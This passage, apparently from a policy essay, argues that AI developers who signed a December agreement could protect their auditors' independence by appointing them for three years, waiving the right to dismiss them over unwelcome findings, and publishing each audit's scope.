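A shortage of auditors can even strengthen an auditor's position, because a developer with only two other firms to turn to will be more reluctant to dismiss the one it has. The signatories could write that protection into their December contracts. Each could appoint its auditor for three years, give up the right to end the contract over an unwelcome finding, and publish the audit's scope. These terms require neither a statute nor more auditors, and a company that wants an honest audit would lose very little by agreeing to them.
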